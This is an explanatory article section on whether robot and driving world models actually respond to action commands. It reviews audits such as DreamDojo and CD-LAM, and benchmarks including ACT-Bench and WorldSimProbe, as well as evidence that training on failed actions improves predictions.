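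Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, put this in a formula. A model trained only on a demonstrator's recordings can settle for

p̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ Σ_b p(s′ | s, b) π(b | s)

The right-hand side is the average result of the demonstrator's actions in state s, and the command a doesn't appear in it. Where the demonstrator nearly always takes the same action, this average is close to the correct prediction for that action, so training has little error left to correct.

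One example is Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target. In the recordings, an agent that is far from the block usually moves towards it. A variant called Avoid-T keeps the same controls but requires the agent to stay away from the block. A model trained on Push-T did badly on Avoid-T, although the positions and moves were familiar and only their combinations were new. In similar tests, models that received exact positions instead of images also got worse, so difficulty extracting positions from images can't be the whole explanation.

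A good imitation score is no better as evidence, because a cloned policy doesn't have to predict effects at all.

### Changing only the action

A proper test tries several actions from one starting state:

1. Put the robot and its surroundings in a known state.
2. Choose an action for reasons unrelated to what the demonstrator would have done there.
3. Record the model's prediction, then carry out the action and record what happens.
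4. Restore the starting state and repeat with a different action.

A simulator can restore a state exactly, but a real robot can do so only approximately. Carrying out the action matters because a model's prediction can depend on the command and still be wrong. For example, the command may be "ten centimetres left" while the model shows the arm moving ten centimetres right.

Some checks need no new recordings. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the command, shuffling commands between clips or supplying a wrong one. If the predictions stay as accurate, the model wasn't using the command. These checks show how the model's prediction depends on the command, because they change only its input. They don't perform do(a), which is an intervention on the world and requires somebody to carry out the action.

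### An audit of DreamDojo

DreamDojo learned first from human video, with latent actions in place of commands, and then from robot recordings with real commands. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested DreamDojo in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* by keeping the first frame fixed and replacing the command.

To measure the result, they tracked up to 16 points on the robot and the objects it handled. They compared each point's movement since the first frame with the most similar movement in a reference video, then averaged the differences, measured in pixels. PSNR explained only 14% of the variation in this error; a video can reproduce the background perfectly and still show the arm in the wrong place.

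When the command was set to zero, the robot in DreamDojo's predictions should have stayed still, but it kept moving. The error was 10.7 pixels for the 2-billion-parameter version and 9.4 pixels for the 14-billion-parameter version. When the commands came from a different video, the robot should have made that video's movements but didn't. The errors were about 24 and 25 pixels, roughly twice as large as with the commands that belonged to the starting frame.

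If nothing else in the scene is moving, the model should predict that the scene stays still under the zero command. The right prediction for a borrowed command isn't obvious, because nobody carried out that command from the new starting position. If an object there would have blocked the arm, the video the command came from is the wrong reference.

Wei and colleagues also tested the inverse model that produces DreamDojo's latent actions. When given the same frame twice, with no change to encode, it still produced a code 0.527 times the typical size. Shifting the whole picture by three pixels produced a code of about the same size. Codes were also more similar for two clips from the same recording that showed different kinds of action than for two clips of the same kind of action from different recordings. Training by reconstruction does nothing to prevent this, as with the trams behind the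 claw machine.

### What CD-LAM changes

Wei and colleagues' remedy, CD-LAM, retrains the inverse model with three terms in its loss:

- **Reconstruction that favours the actor.** A segmentation model outlines the hands or robot and the objects they handle. An error there costs 50 times as much as an error in the background.
- **Grouping by action.** Training pulls together the codes of clips that show the same kind of action, such as pouring, and pushes apart the codes of clips that show different kinds. There are 12 kinds, which come from the datasets' written annotations, and about 37% of the clips have one.
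- **Calibration.** Two identical frames should give a code close to zero. A penalty applies when the code is larger than 5% of a typical one, and another limits how much information the codes carry.

The world model then trains on the new codes, and a small network learns to translate robot commands into them. The human video needs written descriptions of what people were doing, but no robot commands.

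The response to identical frames fell from 0.527 to 0.043. The table shows the errors in the world model's predictions, in pixels.

| Input to the world model | Model size | DreamDojo | CD-LAM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent actions | 2 billion | 34.0 | 19.6 | 42% |
| | 14 billion | 40.3 | 29.9 | 26% |
| Robot commands | 2 billion | 12.6 | 8.2 | 35% |
| | 14 billion | 11.1 | 7.7 | 30% |
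| Zero command | 2 billion | 10.7 | 5.0 | 53% |
| | 14 billion | 9.4 | 2.2 | 77% |
| Commands from another video | 2 billion | 24.4 | 22.6 | 7% |
| | 14 billion | 24.8 | 21.1 | 15% |

Results improved most for the zero command, which is the case closest to what the calibration term trains. They improved least for the borrowed commands, which are the best test of whether the model can predict the effect of an action that doesn't suit the scene. Making DreamDojo seven times larger didn't reliably help, and with latent actions the larger model did worse.

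Cleaner codes also don't guarantee better predictions. When Wei and colleagues removed the calibration term in a separate experiment, the response to a shifted picture rose about fivefold, but the error with robot commands fell from 17.2 to 16.1 pixels.

They also used both sets of codes to pretrain a robot policy. CD-LAM raised success from 95.7% to 96.3% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and from 75.7% to 78.3% on a version with altered lighting, layouts and other conditions. The largest gain, from 28.8% to 33.8%, was on a dozen tasks in another simulator, where the policy had trained in tidy scenes and was tested in randomised ones. Better action-following therefore improved the policies only modestly, and hardly at all in familiar conditions.

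### Predicting with and without the action

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, compare a model's predictions with and without the action in order to train it better. Ordinary training averages the error over the whole picture, most of which is background. CAER gives more weight to the places where the action makes a difference to the prediction:

S = ‖v(z, a) − v(z, no action)‖

weight = S / (average of S over the clip)

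Here v is the model's output at one place in the video, and z is the real future mixed with the noise that the model learns to remove. The action is hidden in 10% of training cases so that the model also learns to predict without it.

Overall benchmark scores rose in all four settings that Fang and colleagues tried. On LIBERO, for example, the score rose from 57.7 to 61.8. The evidence on how well the model follows commands is more mixed. On a two-armed robot benchmark, the overall score rose from 62.4 to 63.1, but the accuracy of the robot's path fell from 0.278 to 0.261.

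The name stands for "causal action effect reweighting", but Fang and colleagues state that S is not an interventional quantity in Pearl's sense, because z comes from the real future, which the action has already affected. If the noise leaves the arm's new position faintly visible, the model can predict the arm correctly without the action. S would then be small even though the action moved the arm.

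Hidden reasons for the action can instead make S large where the action does nothing. Suppose a car's camera can't see a traffic light that the driver can see. The light is red in half of the recordings, and both the driver and the driver of the car in front brake whenever it is red and only then. Assume that the model predicts from the camera's view before anyone brakes, which rules out the leak from the future.

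| | Chance that the car in front stops |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction when the input is "brake" | 100% |
| Model's prediction without the action | 50% |
| Model's prediction when the input is "don't brake" | 0% |
| On the road, if a coin flip makes our driver brake | 50% |
| On the road, if a coin flip stops our driver from braking | 50% |

Adding "brake" to the input changes the prediction for the car in front by 50 percentage points, so CAER would give that car extra weight in training. But our driver's braking has no effect on that car. The model has learned the recordings perfectly, and its prediction depends on the command because the demonstrator's choice is evidence about something hidden, as in the game with two boxes.

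Testing the model on more such recordings wouldn't reveal the error, because the recordings would look the same if a radio link made the car in front brake whenever ours did. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves the general point with a similar pair of environments.

### ACT-Bench

Generated driving videos contain a mistake much like this one. In *ACT-Bench*, Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) describe a video in which the instruction was for the car carrying the camera to slow down and stop. The car ahead also stopped for no apparent reason, which they call causal misalignment. A hidden traffic light might explain this, but they didn't trace the cause.

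ACT-Bench was an early public test of whether driving models follow instructions. It pairs short clips of real driving with paths for the car to follow, such as a left curve or a gradual stop, to make 2,286 combinations. A model generates about four seconds of video for each, and a separate network, 94% accurate on real driving, identifies the manoeuvre. Vista was then a leading model, and its videos showed the requested manoeuvre 31% of the time. The figure was 44% for Terra, built by Arai and colleagues, who also created ACT-Bench, but Terra received instructions at every frame and Vista only once per round of generation.

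The benchmark checks whether the car moves as instructed, but it can't check the consequences for other traffic because nobody drove the alternative paths. Arai and colleagues removed clips in which objects ahead might have affected the result. This made the scores cleaner but left out situations like the stopping car.

### WorldSimProbe

In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) used simulators to supply the missing outcomes. They ran altered actions from known starting states and compared the results with the predictions of six world models, including DreamDojo. The benchmark has more than 18,000 cases in five groups.

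| What the model receives | What it should predict | What Co and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly altered command | A correspondingly small change | Responses were weaker than in the simulator, by varying amounts |
| Movements borrowed from another task | Those movements | Accuracy fell as the movements became less typical of the scene |
| Commands from people and from policies at different stages of training | Each one's speed, hesitations and corrections | Scores were 11 to 16 points lower for early policies than for late ones |
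| Movements that don't make effective contact with an object | The object stays still | Average score of 75 out of 100 with an extra object in view, but 39 when the scene looked like contact |
| Different kinds of contact | The right kind | 41–57% correct for tapping, 0–1% for shaking |

A model whose predictions change too little when the action changes can miss failures. In one cube-stacking example, the simulated robot began to fail consistently once the change to its command passed a certain size. One model kept predicting success until the change was seven times that size, and another until it was 36 times that size. A robot that used either model to check its plans would accept many that don't work.

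Co and colleagues also checked the methods that researchers use to score such videos. For unfamiliar actions, a vision-language model rated 92% of the videos as following the command, while people rated 42% that way. Inferring the action with an inverse model was also unreliable. Even on correct simulator videos, its error was three to six times higher for unfamiliar actions than for a skilled demonstrator's. Direct measurements of the arm's motion agreed much better with people's ratings.

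Tests on familiar movements can also hide differences between world models that affect results on unfamiliar ones. Co and colleagues used three world models to generate training data for one task. The resulting policies succeeded 78–86% of the time on standard movements, but only 53%, 34% and 21% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The more accurate a world model was on altered actions, the more often its policy succeeded on the unfamiliar movements.

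Scores have since improved. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that *PrimeSim* averages 66.6 on the LIBERO part of the benchmark, compared with 55.5 for the best earlier model and 50.0 for DreamDojo. PrimeSim led in four of the five groups, but another model still did better on small changes to a command. For this test, Davies and colleagues added altered movements and scenes with swapped objects to PrimeSim's training data, so the gain may come as much from the data as from the model's design.

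### Why failed actions are worth collecting

Most robot recordings show somebody succeeding, so they contain little evidence about actions that fail.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled this gap by altering successful demonstrations to several different degrees, for example by making the arm overshoot or let go too early. They ran each altered version from the original starting state and trained existing world models on both the successes and the failures.

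On one group of LIBERO tasks, a model with ordinary extra training gave a high success score to 80% of the action sequences that had failed. After training on the altered actions, the figure was 30%, though it averaged 38% over four training runs. The probability that the model scored a random success above a random failure rose from about 50%, which is chance, to 74%. On a cup-picking task with a real robot arm, a video model's predictions for failing actions looked more like success in 27 of 30 cases when it was trained only on successes. After training on altered actions as well, this fell to 10 of 30.

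A model can also reduce false optimism by predicting failure for everything. On a group of longer tasks, the models gave high scores to only 2.5% of the failing sequences, but they also gave low scores to about 99% of the successful ones. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the average scores of successful and failing actions. With the same number of failures per task, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124, compared with 0.014 for failures from a policy's own new attempts.

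One likely reason is that altered demonstrations show a success and a failure from the same start, so only the action can explain the difference. A policy's own failures may instead come from harder situations. If a robot mostly drops wet cups, a model might learn to predict failure from wetness rather than the grip.

Other studies also found failures useful. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) found that when contact failed, existing world models did barely better than a prediction that nothing would move. Training on simulated failures reduced the squared error on real ones by about 15%. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed attempts at Push-T lowered a cloned policy's success from 15.1% to 13.6%, because the policy copied the failures. A policy that practised inside a world model trained on these attempts improved slightly, from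 17.3% to 18.5% on average.

A world model may not always need failures in its final training data. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one whose final training used only successful demonstrations, yet it generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. Those failures would be evidence that the model predicts the effects of actions only if they matched what the same commands do on the robot.

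Altered demonstrations also stay close to what people have already done. When Xu and colleagues left one type of alteration out of training, what the model learned from the other types transferred unevenly to the missing one. A model that has seen a robot drop a cup by letting go too early may still be wrong about what happens when the robot tilts its wrist.
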